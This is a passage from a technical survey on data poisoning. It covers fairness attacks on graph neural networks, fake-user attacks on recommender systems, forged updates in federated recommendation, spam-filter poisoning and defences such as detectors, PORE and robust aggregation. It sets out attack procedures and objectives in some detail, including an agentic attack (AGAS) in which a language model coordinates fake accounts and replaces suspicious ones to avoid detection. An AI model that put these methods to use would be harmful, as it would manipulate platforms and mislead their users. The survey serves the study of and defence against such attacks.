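Memory and running time also limit some of these attacks. FATE needs a table with an entry for every pair of nodes, or about 4.6 billion entries for the larger Pokec-z, and it ran out of memory on that graph. G-FairAttack took almost 26 hours on DBLP and did not finish on either large Pokec graph within three days. NIFA took about two minutes on DBLP and less than three on each Pokec graph.

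Figge, Gunneweg and colleagues (2025) replicated NIFA in *Reassessing Fairness* and confirmed its main result, that the attack makes standard GNNs less fair while preserving their accuracy. They could only partly confirm that NIFA beats other attacks, because they had trouble reproducing the other attacks. NIFA also worked when the sensitive attribute had more than two values, but its effect varied more on graphs with mixed or very high homophily.

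### How realistic are the attacks and the graphs?

All four attacks assume that the attacker knows every node's sensitive attribute. This is plausible for a region shown on a public profile, but much less so for race in a bank's records. Kang and colleagues suggest a malicious banker as the attacker, and such an insider might have the data. Hussain and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker has fewer labels, but not when sensitive attributes are missing or wrong. Wrong guesses would presumably weaken the attack, since some links would join people in the same group.

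The ability to change links is just as important. Adding 62,000 random links to Pokec-z would require control over the connections of thousands of strangers. Zhang and colleagues imagine an attacker who hijacks inactive accounts, but their method may choose links between any two users. NIFA's attack with 102 fake accounts would be easier to carry out, particularly because Luo and colleagues describe Pokec's links as one-way follows, which may not need the other person's consent. The attacker would still need a copy of the whole graph to choose whom to follow.

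Some benchmark graphs link nodes because they are similar, not because they have a recorded relationship. Bail, which Kang and colleagues used, contains 18,876 criminal defendants and links those with similar criminal records and demographics. A 5% budget allows about 15,600 changes to these links, but a developer could undo them all by recalculating the links from the records. A real attacker would have to alter the records themselves, which none of these experiments on Bail tested.

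The social graphs have a different weakness, which is that no predicted outcome is clearly favourable. The Pokec data identify fields of work and regions only by unexplained numbers, and the DBLP labels are research areas. A wider gap on these graphs shows that an attacker can make predictions depend more on group membership, but it does not show that anyone would lose a loan or a job.

Better test data are starting to appear. *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (2025) introduced large graphs built from facts about people and their relationships, including sensitive attributes, and used them to compare methods for making GNNs fair. Running the four attacks on these graphs, with equal budgets and the same victims, would give a much better comparison than the existing results.

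## How do fake users change what a recommender shows?

Fake users add ratings or clicks that link the attacker's item to things real people already like. The recommender treats these accounts as ordinary customers and shows the item to others with similar tastes. The effect varies widely. With fake accounts equal to 1% of genuine users, one attack put an item in the top 10 recommendations of 44% of Yelp users. Another attack used the same share of fake accounts on a film dataset with far fewer missing ratings, and gained an item only about four extra viewers.

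Researchers measure an attack's success by the exposure ratio (ER@K), the share of eligible users who see the attacker's item among their top K recommendations. Most papers call it the hit ratio. An attacker can also push a rival's item down the rankings, usually by promoting other items above it.

### How recommenders learn

A recommender starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, so anyone who can open an account can add a row. A cell holds a rating, or a 1 if the user clicked on or bought the item. Most cells are empty, and the recommender predicts which of the items with empty cells each user would like.

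Neighbourhood methods compare rows or columns directly. A common measure for columns is cosine similarity. For a table of 1s and blanks, it is the number of users who chose both items, divided by the square root of the product of the numbers who chose each. Suppose four users chose a popular item and a fifth chose the target. Nobody chose both, so the similarity is 0. If two fake users choose both items, the popular item has six users, the target has three, and two users chose both. The similarity rises to 2/√(6 × 3), or about 0.47, and the recommender may now suggest the target to the four real users who chose the popular item.

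This is harder when more real users have chosen the popular item. If 400 had, two fake users would raise the similarity only to 0.06, and it would take about 115 fake users to reach 0.47.

Random-walk methods treat the table as a graph that links each user to the items they rated. To make recommendations for a user, the system simulates a walker who starts at that user and moves along links at random, choosing highly rated ones more often. At each step, the walker jumps back to the start with a fixed probability, say 0.3. The system recommends the items where the walker spends the most time, among those the user hasn't rated. In the example, a walker who starts at a fan of the popular item could not reach the target before the attack. Afterwards, if all ratings are equal, the walker goes to the popular item, then to a fake user with probability 2/6, then to the target with probability 1/2.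 The walker must also avoid jumping back at each step, so the chance of making this trip in the first three steps is 0.7³ × 1/6, or about 6%.

Matrix factorisation gives each user u a short list of numbers x_u and each item i a list y_i of the same length. The predicted rating is their product, x_u·y_i. Training minimises

Σ(r_ui − x_u·y_i)² + λ(Σ‖x_u‖² + Σ‖y_i‖²),

where r_ui is a known rating, the first sum runs over all known ratings, and λ keeps the numbers small. The lists come to represent tastes and traits, though nobody labels them. A fake user who loves both a hit film and the target pulls the two films' lists towards each other.

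Neural recommenders also learn such lists, but pass them through a neural network, which can capture patterns that a simple product misses.

### Fake users made by simple rules

A typical fake user gives the target the highest rating and rates other items, called filler items, to resemble real people. In 2004, Lam and Riedl studied two simple ways to choose and rate filler items. In a "random attack", the attacker picks them at random and draws their ratings from a bell curve fitted to all ratings on the site. In an "average attack", the attacker also picks them at random but draws each item's rating from a curve fitted to that item's ratings, so the fake ratings agree better with real users' opinions.

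A bandwagon attack includes some popular items among the filler, because many real users have rated them. None of these attacks requires knowing the recommender's algorithm.

### Optimising against a random walk

Fang, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, chose the filler items by optimisation instead. They assume the attacker knows that the recommender uses random walks and knows all the ratings, which are public on many sites.

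The exposure ratio changes in jumps, so the attack needs a smoother objective. Let p_ui be the share of time that a walker from user u spends at item i, and let t be the target. The loss for user u is

l_u = Σ g(p_ui − p_ut), with g(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x/b)),

summed over the items currently in the user's top 10. Each term is near 1 if the item is well ahead of the target, ½ if they are level, and near 0 if the target is well ahead. The constant b, set to 0.01, controls how sharply g changes. The attacker then minimises

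‖w‖² + λ Σ l_u,

where w holds the new fake user's ratings, λ is a weight, and the sum covers the real users who have not rated the target. The first term discourages the fake user from rating too much.

The attack builds one fake user at a time:

1. Add a fake user with an adjustable rating, from 0 to 5, for every item.
2. Calculate how a small change in each rating would alter every real user's walk. Differentiating the equation for the walk gives a set of linear equations, which the attacker solves by repeated updating.
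3. Move the ratings a small step in the direction that lowers the objective, and repeat.
4. Keep the 10 items with the largest ratings as filler. Give the target a 5, and draw the filler ratings from each item's own bell curve, as in an average attack.
5. Leave this fake user in the graph and start on the next.

The attacker uses optimisation only to choose which items a fake user rates. They replace the optimised ratings with realistic ones, because the optimised ratings are approximate and realistic ratings make the fake user similar to more real users.

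The researchers tested the attack on MovieLens-100K, which has 943 users and 1,682 films, and on Amazon Instant Video, which has 5,073 users and 10,843 videos. With 1% fake users, exposure of a randomly chosen film rose from 0.22% to 0.69%, compared with 0.30% for the simple attacks. Exposure of a random video rose from 0.19% to 6.25%, compared with 3.97% for the average attack.

Fang and colleagues highlight a 580-fold increase in the share of users reached by unpopular videos, from 0.01% to 5.76%. That ratio is very sensitive to rounding, because 0.01% is about half a user out of 5,073. The average attack achieved a 320-fold increase. With 5% fake users, the optimised attack reached 28.5% of users and the best of the other attacks reached 25.8%.

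Optimising the fake users helped even less when the attacker guessed the wrong kind of recommender. The researchers fed the same fake users to a matrix factorisation system. On the video data, 1% fake users raised exposure from 0.01% to 41.6% with the optimised attack and to 41.4% with the random one. On MovieLens, both attacks raised it from 1.0% to about 1.2%.

### Attacks on matrix factorisation

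Li and colleagues had already attacked matrix factorisation in 2016. According to Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, Li's group aimed to change the predictions for all the empty cells in the table, not just to get one item into people's top 10. One version of the attack chose filler items at random, while the other imitated real users' ratings and kept the items with the most extreme values.

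Fang and colleagues instead optimised for the top 10, with the same smooth loss as in the random-walk attack. To find the gradient, they worked out how an item's list y_i responds when a fake user changes its rating w:

dy_i/dw = (λI + Σ x_u x_uᵀ + z zᵀ)⁻¹ z.

Here z is the fake user's list, I is the identity matrix, and the sum covers the real users who rated the item. This is the optimality-condition method used against classifiers, simplified by holding the users' lists fixed. Suppose each user's list is the single number 1 and λ is tiny. The response is then 1 divided by the number of raters, including the fake one. It is 1/6 for an item with 5 real ratings and 1/501 for an item with 500, so the obscure item is more than 80 times easier to move.

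The attack also ignores most real users. It uses influence functions to estimate how much each user's ratings affect predictions for the target, and optimises only for the 400 most influential. (The researchers prove that their selection method achieves at least 63% of the greatest possible influence. Since they define a group's influence as the sum of its members', taking the top 400 is in fact exactly optimal.)

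Each fake user rated 20 filler items. On Yelp, adding fake users equal to 0.5% of the real ones raised exposure from 0.15% to 22.6%, compared with 17.6% for the better of Li and colleagues' two attacks. Optimising for all users instead of the 400 influential ones gave 23.0%, so the selection made no real difference. It helped more on Amazon Digital Music, where exposure was 15.2% with the selection and 13.6% without. The advantage over Li and colleagues' attacks was greatest with the fewest fake users. With 0.3% fake users on the music data, exposure reached 5.4%, compared with 1.4% for the better of their attacks.

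### Attacks on neural recommenders

Retraining a neural recommender after every small change to a fake rating takes too long. In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021) instead trained a surrogate model to behave as if the attack had already succeeded, then looked for fake users whose ratings would fit it.

The attacker first adds a fake user who has rated only the target, and trains the surrogate normally. The attacker then continues training with an extra loss term that rewards the surrogate for recommending the target widely, uses this altered surrogate to predict which items the fake user would like, and takes the top 30 as filler. Each time an item is used, the attack makes it less likely to be chosen for later fake users, so that the target becomes linked to a wider range of items.

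Adding 5% fake users to MovieLens-100K raised the exposure of randomly chosen films from 0.25% to 1.51%. The best earlier attack, by Li and colleagues, reached 0.90%. The gap was wider for unpopular films, at 2.06% against 0.33%. On the larger MovieLens-1M, 302 fake users raised exposure from 0.17% to 0.99%, or about 50 extra viewers, one for every six fake accounts.

### Why some tables are so much easier to poison

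The next table compares the three optimised attacks when fake users number 1% of real users and targets are chosen at random. The comparison attack is the better of Li and colleagues' two attacks for matrix factorisation, and the random attack for the others. The last column is the change in exposure multiplied by the number of real users.

| Attack and recommender | Data | Cells filled | Fake users | ER@10 before | Comparison attack | Optimised attack | Extra viewers per fake user |
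|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues (2018), random walk | MovieLens-100K | 6.3% | 9 | 0.22% | 0.30% | 0.69% | 0.5 |
| Fang and colleagues (2018), random walk | Amazon Instant Video | 0.09% | 51 | 0.19% | 3.8% | 6.3% | 6 |
| Fang and colleagues (2020), factorisation | Amazon Digital Music | 0.06% | 88 | 0.17% | 19.9% | 25.7% | 26 |
| Fang and colleagues (2020), factorisation | Yelp | 0.17% | 115 | 0.15% | 41.6% | 44.2% | 44 |
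| Huang and colleagues, neural | MovieLens-100K | 6.3% | 9 | 0.25% | 0.34% | 0.46% | 0.2 |
| Huang and colleagues, neural | Last.fm (music) | 3.3% | 7 | 0.24% | 0.48% | 0.68% | 0.4 |

Success depended more on the data than on the sophistication of the attack. The average Amazon video has fewer than five ratings, so 51 fake users turn an obscure video into one of the better-rated items on the site. The average MovieLens film has 59 ratings, and nine more hardly change its standing. These figures are not evidence that neural recommenders are safer, because Huang and colleagues tested theirs only on dense rating data. They had removed every Last.fm user and artist with fewer than 10 ratings.

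### Promoting an item through another item

On a platform with a million users, 1% means 10,000 fake accounts. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tries to promote a target item with only 0.1% or 0.05%, which is 1,000 or 500 accounts. The fake users promote a second item, the trigger, which the intended audience is more likely to accept than the target. They also choose the target, so the recommender learns to associate the two items, as in the cosine example.

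The attacker has part of the site's data but does not know its algorithm. To pick the trigger item, the attacker runs one round of optimisation on each candidate and keeps the one that responds best. The attack then adjusts the fake users' other choices to promote the trigger and the target together, with equal weight. Checking all 20,679 items in an Amazon book dataset took 3.4 hours, while checking only the 500 most popular took about eight minutes and kept 95% of the effect.

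On the book data, ten fake users put the target in the top 20 recommendations of 1.14% of the intended audience, up from zero. An earlier attack with the same budget had no effect. The audience was a cluster of readers with similar tastes, and the percentages fit a group of about 1,050, so 1.14% would be 12 people. For a random third of all users, exposure was 0.40%, and with five fake users it was 0.01%. On MovieLens-1M, three fake users raised exposure from 5.4% to 6.5%, but a second measurement without any attack gave 5.8%, so some of the rise may be chance.

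### Fake accounts run by language models

All of these attackers plan their fake users in advance. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, built AGAS, a system that changes its plan during the attack. In each round, a language model assigns every fake account a role. Some accounts test what the platform accepts, some rate ordinary items as cover, some promote the target, and some do nothing.

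The coordinator tracks the target's average rank in the recommendation lists shown to its own accounts. If rating the target directly improves that rank, the coordinator treats the recommender as similar to matrix factorisation and continues with direct ratings. If not, it treats the recommender as graph-based and promotes the target through other items rated by the target's real users. AGAS has no access to real users' recommendations, but it uses their ratings and checks which of its own actions the platform has accepted. When acceptance falls, it slows down or replaces the most suspicious accounts.

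The AGAS attack raised an unpopular film's exposure from 0.18% to 4.0% on MovieLens-100K with matrix factorisation, while the best rival attack run by language models reached 1.4%. AGAS took about 24 minutes to get a target into the top 10, whereas attacks that train their own models took hours.

The size of AGAS's lead is uncertain. In the main comparison on factorisation and neural recommenders, it reached 2.4 to 2.9 times as many users as the best rival run by language models. In a separate comparison of different language models, it reached only about 1.2 times as many. Nguyen and colleagues do not explain the difference or give the number of fake users behind the main results. Exposure also depended on the language model. It was 4.2% with Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.2% with the much smaller Gemma 2 2B.

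### Detecting fake users

A platform can try to remove fake users before training, usually by looking for odd rating patterns. One common measure takes the gap between a user's rating and the item's average, divides it by the item's number of ratings, and averages the result over everything the user rated. A fake user who gives five stars to an item with few ratings and a low average scores high.

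Fang and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on five such measures, using 150 real users and 150 fake ones made by the same attack it was tested on. On the video data with 1% fake users, it missed 22% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 7.3% of real users. Real users far outnumber fake ones, so catching 40 fakes meant also removing about 370 real users. The platform could still show those 370 people popular items, but not personal recommendations. Removing the flagged users cut the target's exposure from 6.3% to 2.0%.

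Removing suspected fake users worked less well against larger attacks. In a similar test on Yelp by Fang and colleagues (2020), it cut exposure from 22.6% to 4.7% for an attack with 0.5% fake users, but only from 54.3% to 39.7% for one with 3%.

Huang and colleagues used a detector with a second check, which looks for items that received top ratings from several suspicious users and clears any suspect who gave none of those items a top rating. Against simple attacks on MovieLens-100K, the detector raised almost no false alarms and missed at most 6% of fakes. Against their own optimised attack, it missed 23% to 38% of fakes and flagged 13% of real users. With 1% fake users, that means removing about 120 real users to catch six fakes. Still, with 0.5% or 1% fake users, the detector removed the optimised attack's advantage. Its exposure was 0.3%, no better than for the simple attacks.

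Attackers can adapt to such checks. When Huang and colleagues no longer required fake users to rate the target, their attack with 5% fake users still raised exposure from 0.25% to 0.64%, while the simple attacks stopped working. Mao and colleagues built a detector for users who choose unusual pairs of items. Given one fake user and one real user, it ranked the fake as more suspicious 72% of the time. When only 30% of the fake users chose both trigger and target, the detector's success rate fell to 61%, but exposure also fell, from 0.74% to 0.40%.

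Some reports of fake users evading detection are less impressive than they look. Mao and colleagues also tried an existing detector, which ranked the fake user as more suspicious than a real one at most 22% of the time. Random ranking would score 50%, so the detector could tell them apart but ranked them the wrong way round. Reversing its output would give at least 78%, but the defender would have to know to do this, and the reversed detector would probably miss other attacks.

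The AGAS results have a similar oddity. Five detectors caught only 26% to 35% of AGAS's fake accounts, compared with 57% to 89% of a rival attack's. But the detectors' overall accuracy of at most 40%, together with the other reported figures, implies that they flagged real users more often than fake ones.

### PORE: a guaranteed overlap

Detectors depend on how fake users behave. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, proposed a defence whose guarantee holds whatever the fake users rate. It works with any recommendation algorithm:

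1. Draw a random sample of users and train a recommender on their ratings alone.
2. Let it recommend items to the users in the sample.
3. Repeat with many samples, and show each user the N items that their recommenders suggested most often.

If the samples are small, many contain no fake users. Suppose a site has 1,000 real users and 10 fake ones. About 60% of samples of 50 users contain no fakes, compared with 0.1% of samples of 500. The fake users can influence only the votes from samples that include them, so an item with a big enough lead keeps its place.

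The method guarantees that, with at most e fake users, at least r of the N items that a user would have seen without the attack stay on that user's list. Jia and colleagues calculate r for each user from the vote shares and e. They can also apply the method to the items that a user is known to like. If at least 3 of those are guaranteed to appear in a list of 10, the list's precision cannot fall below 30%.

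The small samples behind this protection give each recommender little to learn from. With samples of 50 from 1,000 users, only one in 20 recommenders votes on any given person's list, so PORE has to train many of them, though they can run in parallel. On three MovieLens datasets without an attack, Jia and colleagues found PORE's recommendations comparable in quality to those of a standard system trained on everyone. The fake users described above had little effect in two of those datasets, MovieLens-100K and MovieLens-1M.

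PORE's guarantee is also a poor fit for item promotion, because Jia and colleagues designed it for attacks that make recommendations worse in general. An attacker promoting an item needs only one place on the list, so if PORE guarantees 9 of a user's 10 items, the tenth could still be the attacker's.

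## How can recommendations be poisoned for one group of users?

The attacker creates fake users who like both the target item and items that one group already likes. The recommender then links the target item to that group. Keeping the item away from everyone else is harder, because people outside the group share many of its tastes. In one recent attack on MovieLens-1M, the target item appeared in the top five recommendations for every eligible group member and for 3.8% of other users. That 3.8% probably still outnumbered the group.

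### The segment attack

In 2005, Mobasher, Burke and colleagues introduced the segment attack, which promotes an item to a chosen audience, in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*. In their example, the writer of a children's fantasy book would rather reach Harry Potter readers than gardeners. Each fake user gives the top rating to the target item and a few items the audience loves, and the lowest rating to everything else. The attacker needs no data from the site, only a rough idea of what the audience likes.

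The victim was a neighbourhood recommender that compares items. It predicts user u's rating of item i as

Σ s_ij r_uj / Σ s_ij,

summed over the items j most similar to i, where r_uj is the user's rating of item j and s_ij is the similarity between the two items. Before comparing items, the recommender subtracts each user's average rating. A fake user who gives 5 to the target and three horror films, and 1 to more than 1,600 other films, has an average just above 1. The four films lie far above that average and the rest slightly below it, so the fake user makes the target similar to the three horror films and to nothing else.

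If those three films become the target's only neighbours, all equally similar to it, a horror fan who rated them 5, 4 and 5 gets a predicted rating of 4.7 for the target, while someone who rated them 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.7. The same fake users therefore get the target recommended to horror fans but not to people who dislike horror.

Mobasher and colleagues tested this on MovieLens-100K. Their segment was everyone who had given at least 4 stars to three of five films: *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*. They published charts instead of exact figures, but the target's exposure and predicted rating clearly rose much more inside the segment than among all users. The exposure chart for the segment attack runs to 60%, while the one for two older attacks stops at 3%, which suggests the segment attack was much stronger.

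The effect was strongest when group members had to like three of the films, but it was still strong when they had to like only two. Burke, Mobasher and Bhaumik reported that the attack also works against recommenders that compare users instead of items.

### Why the target reaches other groups

Matrix factorisation gives each item a single list of numbers and uses it for every user. An attacker who changes the target item's list to suit one group therefore changes the item's predicted rating for everyone. Shams and Leith (2023), in *Evaluating Impact of User-Cluster Targeted Attacks in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders*, worked out how this happens.

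Let x_g be the typical vector for users in the chosen group g. If the fake users have this same vector and the recommender updates only the target item's vector, the item's vector moves in the direction A⁻¹x_g, where A = λI + Σ x_u x_uᵀ and the sum is over the real users who have rated the item. The item's predicted rating in another group h, with typical vector x_h, then changes in proportion to x_h·A⁻¹x_g.

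For a target item with no real ratings, A is λI, so the change in group h relative to group g is (x_h·x_g)/(x_g·x_g). Shams and Leith published typical lists for four taste clusters in MovieLens-100K. If an attacker targets the cluster used in their experiments, this ratio is between 0.61 and 0.69 for the other three. Raising the predicted rating by one star in the targeted cluster would therefore raise it by about two thirds of a star in each of the others. This happens because the clusters have similar tastes. If two groups had opposite tastes, raising the rating in one would lower it in the other.

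Real ratings protect an item only if they come from the chosen group. Shams and Leith simulated 1,000 users based on the MovieLens data and added 100 fake ones. Their figures imply that the attack raised the target's predicted rating in the chosen cluster by about 2.2 stars when 5 of its members had rated the item, and by about 0.6 when 250 had. When the real ratings came from the other three clusters instead, going from 5 to 250 ratings per cluster reduced the effect only from about 2.7 stars to 2.5. An item that is well known elsewhere can therefore still be easy to promote to a group that has ignored it. (The budget was large, at one fake user for every ten real ones.)

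### Recent attacks on centralised recommenders

Some people need more fake users than others before the target item reaches their list. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uplift Modeling for Target User Attacks on Recommender Systems*, divide a limited number of fake users accordingly. For each possible number of fake users per person, the attacker simulates about ten attacks on a surrogate model and records how often the target item reaches each person's list. An optimisation then allocates the fake users to reach as many people as possible. If a third fake user would raise one person's chance of seeing the item by 20 percentage points and another's by nothing, the first person gets it.

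An attacker without a surrogate model can instead count the paths between a person and the target item. Each path goes from the person to an item they like, then to another user who likes that item, then to the target. A fake user who likes the target and shares 15 liked items with the person adds 15 paths. Wang and colleagues found that predicted scores rise with the number of paths.

They tested the method on MovieLens-1M with 100 fake users and 50 hard-to-reach target users who had shown some interest in the film's category. The victim was LightGCN, a recommender built as a graph neural network. An existing attack aimed at all users got the film into the top ten of one target user, and the 2005 segment attack also reached one. When the researchers aimed the first attack at the group, it reached 12 target users, and when they also allocated the budget by difficulty, it reached 16.

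The difference between 12 and 16 may be partly chance. Wang and colleagues say they averaged five runs, but all their figures for groups of 50 correspond to whole numbers of people, which suggests single runs. The segment attack also looks less weak on a larger group. With 500 target users and the same budget, it reached about 75 of them, while the best attack reached about 215.

That method counts only successes inside the group and does nothing to limit the effect on other users. In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) also penalised high scores for the target among users outside the group. They tried to promote films to the 1,705 women in their version of MovieLens-1M but not to the 4,309 men. Before each time it adjusts the fake users, their method shifts the surrogate's parameters slightly in the direction that most weakens the attack. This makes the poison less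 dependent on the details of the surrogate.

Xie and colleagues measured the gap between the shares of women and men who saw at least one of five target films in their top ten recommendations. For popular films on the LightGCN recommender, the gap was 3.5 points before the attack, 5.0 after an earlier attack and 6.3 when they added their method to that attack. For unpopular films, it rose only from 0 to 0.75 points. The 600% improvement they report for unpopular films on another recommender was a rise from 0.14 to 1.05 points. The gap also doesn't show how many men saw the films, and that number may have risen too.

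A group defined by gender is probably hard to target, because men and women like many of the same films. The attack by Mao and colleagues also worked better on a group with shared tastes. They explain that it is easier to find a trigger item that appeals to most of such a group.

### Federated recommendation

The attacks above poison a central table of ratings. In federated recommendation, each phone keeps its user's history and the list of numbers that describes the user's tastes. The server holds only the items' lists and the weights of the network that combines the two kinds of list. Training repeats three steps:

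1. The server sends the items' lists and the network to the phones.
2. Each phone trains on its own history and calculates how the lists and the network should change.
3. The phones send these changes, called updates, to the server, which averages and applies them.

An attacker with a few accounts could give them false histories. In *Spattack* (Yan, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), the attacker's accounts instead send forged updates, which need not match any history. Strictly speaking, this is model poisoning, which is closely related to data poisoning but gives the attacker more freedom. The attacker sees only what the server sends to every phone, not other users' histories.

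The attacker defines the group by a list of items, such as medicines and walking sticks to reach older people. Members are users who have used every item on the list. In each round, the attacker's accounts do the following:

1. Widen the item set by averaging the lists of numbers for the chosen items and adding the items most similar to that average.
2. Imitate members by creating lists for imaginary users who like the widened set but not the target, so that they stand for members who are hard to win over. Imitate outsiders with imaginary users who like random other items.
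3. Push the two kinds of imitation apart by adding a penalty of ½ max(0, δ − distance)² for each pair, where δ is the distance at which the penalty stops.
4. Calculate an update that raises the target's score for the imitation members and lowers it for the imitation outsiders. The update also moves the target's list towards those of the widened set.
5. Adjust how much weight each group gets. If the target is still far down the members' recommendations, their part of the update gets more weight. If it is already far down the outsiders' recommendations, theirs gets less.

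The adjustment in the last step grows with (e/T)², where e is the current round and T is the total number of rounds. It therefore has little effect early on, when the rankings are still unreliable.

### How precise was Spattack?

Yan and colleagues calculated the exposure ratio separately for members and outsiders, leaving out anyone who had already used the target item. The two ratios correspond to target damage and collateral damage. The attacker controlled 0.1% of accounts on MovieLens-1M and 0.2% on the other two datasets, one of which came from the games platform Steam.

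| Dataset | Attacker's accounts | Members, top 5 | Outsiders, top 5 | Members, top 10 | Outsiders, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | about 2 | 100% | 6.3% | 100% | 38.4% |
| MovieLens-1M | about 6 | 100% | 3.8% | 100% | 12.3% |
| Steam | 7 or 8 | 100% | 6.3% | 100% | 57.7% |

The groups were small because members had to have all 10 chosen films, or all 5 chosen games, in their histories. Only seven people qualified on MovieLens-100K, and the attack also put the target in the top five recommendations of about 59 people outside the group. Judging from the percentages for Steam, the group there had about 61 members, while more than 2,000 outsiders saw the target in their top ten. A marketer who wanted to reach older people would need a looser definition, which would make the attack less precise. When the MovieLens-100K list had only 5 films, the group grew to 30, and the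 share of outsiders who saw the target in their top five rose from 6.3% to 10.2%.

Earlier attacks on federated recommenders were designed to reach everyone and were usually much less selective. On MovieLens-1M, two of them put the target in every user's top five. But on Steam, PIECKUEA, an attack that uses popular items to stand in for real users, put the target in the top ten for 77% of members and only 4% of outsiders. It scored 86 to Spattack's 71 on Yan and colleagues' own overall measure, which averages the share of members reached and the share of outsiders spared. The chosen items were all fairly popular, so people who had used every one of them may have been more responsive to attacks based on popular items. If so, some of Spattack's selectivity may also come from how the group was defined.

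The next table shows what happened to top-ten exposure when the researchers removed parts of the attack.

| Version | MovieLens-1M: members | MovieLens-1M: outsiders | Steam: members | Steam: outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 100% | 12.3% | 100% | 57.7% |
| Imitations not pushed apart | 66.7% | 0.5% | 59.0% | 2.6% |
| Item set not widened | 100% | 14.1% | 100% | 78.4% |
| Target not moved towards the widened set | 100% | 15.1% | 100% | 41.3% |
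| Weights not adjusted | 79.5% | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |
| None of these four additions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pushing the imitations apart was meant to help the attack distinguish the two groups, but it mainly made the attack stronger. Without this step, the attack missed a third or more of the members but reached very few outsiders. On Steam, this weaker version scored 78 on the overall measure, better than the full attack. An attacker who cared most about staying unnoticed might prefer it.

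The attack hardly changed the quality of other recommendations, so a company that monitored only that quality would have no reason to suspect an attack. Yan and colleagues measured quality by hiding one item from each user's history and checking how often the recommender put it in the top ten. On MovieLens-1M, the rate was 7.83% without the attack and 7.85% with it. On Steam, it fell from 7.97% to 7.86%.

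### Can the server ignore forged updates?

Robust aggregation replaces the server's plain average with a rule that limits the influence of unusual updates. Yan and colleagues tested seven defences, including three well-known rules of this kind:

- A norm bound limits the length of each update, much like a cap on the values that enter an average.
- The median takes the middle value for each parameter, so a few extreme values have little effect.
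- Krum keeps only the single update that is closest to the others and discards the rest.

The table shows top-ten exposure under each rule.

| Rule | MovieLens-1M: members | MovieLens-1M: outsiders | Steam: members | Steam: outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 12.3% | 100% | 57.7% |
| Norm bound | 87.9% | 5.5% | 100% | 11.0% |
| Median | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Krum | 100% | 24.5% | 100% | 100% |

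The median stopped the attack completely on both MovieLens datasets but made it worse on Steam, where every outsider saw the target too. This is probably because items in the Steam data have fewer real users. An average film in MovieLens-1M has about 270 ratings, while an average game in the Steam data has about 22 users, so there are fewer genuine updates to outnumber the forged ones. Yan and colleagues also found that the median stops working once the attacker controls 1% of accounts, which is about 60 accounts on MovieLens-1M.

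The norm bound mostly protected users outside the target group, which makes the attack more precise and perhaps harder to notice. Krum failed on both datasets and roughly doubled the exposure of users outside the group on MovieLens-1M. Aggressive filtering can help an attacker by discarding the few honest updates about rarely used items. Yan and colleagues give this explanation for a similar result with another defence, Bulyan.

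The median also discards much of the information in honest phones' updates. On MovieLens-1M, it lowered the recommender's rate of finding the hidden item from 7.85% to about 6.9%, a much bigger loss than the attack itself caused. Yan and colleagues suggest keeping the median update and a few close to it, to preserve more of this information.

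## What happens when users produce the training data themselves?

When users produce the training data, an attacker can poison the system just by using it. Researchers have ruined a spam filter by poisoning 1% of its training messages, planted false claims in a small language model with a few hundred votes, and pushed videos into YouTube's recommendations from a single computer. Documented cases outside research are rare.

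### Four routes into the training data

Users supply training data when they rate, report or click on items, upload content to a site, or publish text that a developer later collects.

| Route | Who can write | How much | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports and ratings | Anyone who can send an email or open an account | Many messages or votes each, unless the service sets a limit | Mostly software, by methods that companies seldom publish |
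| Clicks | Often anyone with a browser | Thousands a day from one computer | Software that looks for unnatural patterns |
| Uploads | Anyone, or anyone with an account | Whatever the site's moderators leave up | Moderators, often only after publication |
| Public text collected later | Anyone who can publish a page or buy a web address | As many pages as the developer happens to collect | The developer's filters, since nobody can read it all |

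### Spam filters that learn from incoming mail

SpamBayes was a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked it with ordinary emails. They assumed that an organisation regularly retrained the filter on everyone's mail. The attacker could write the body of an email but not its headers. The filter always learned the attack emails as spam, which was the correct label, so the attacker didn't need to control the labels.

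If we ignore a correction for rare words, SpamBayes gives each word a score of s/(s + h), where s is the share of spam emails that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate ones. Suppose the training set has 5,000 emails of each kind, and "invoice" appears in 10 spam emails and 50 legitimate ones. Its score is 0.17, which makes an email containing it more likely to be classified as legitimate. An attacker then sends 101 spam emails that each contain an entire English dictionary. "Invoice" now appears in 111 of 5,101 spam emails, and its score rises to 0.69. The score of a word found in 40% of both kinds of mail rises only from 0.50 to 0.51. The attack therefore works mainly through rarer words, which are often the most useful for recognising legitimate mail.

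In the experiments, 101 such emails in a training set of 10,000 made the filter misclassify so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing from using it. A list of 90,000 words common in online newsgroups did more damage than a dictionary of 98,568 words because the list included slang and misspellings.

Even with a 1% budget, the attacker wrote about three quarters of the text, because the attack emails were very long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained six to seven times as many words as all the original mail together. In *interesting paper* (Mason, 2008), on the SpamBayes mailing list, SpamAssassin's creator Justin Mason proposed the obvious remedy of limiting how many words the filter learns from any one message.

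Nelson and colleagues also tried a targeted attack, which a contractor might use against a rival's bid. The attacker sends spam containing words that the bid will probably use, such as the rival's name and products. With 300 attack emails and a training set of 5,000, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in a target email changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets. (The researchers call 300 emails 16% of the training set, but it is 6%.) With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

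The targeted attack was harder to detect than the dictionary attack. Nelson and colleagues measured how much each new email harmed a small test filter, and this caught every dictionary attack email they tried. It missed the targeted emails because they affect only how the filter classifies a message that hasn't arrived yet.

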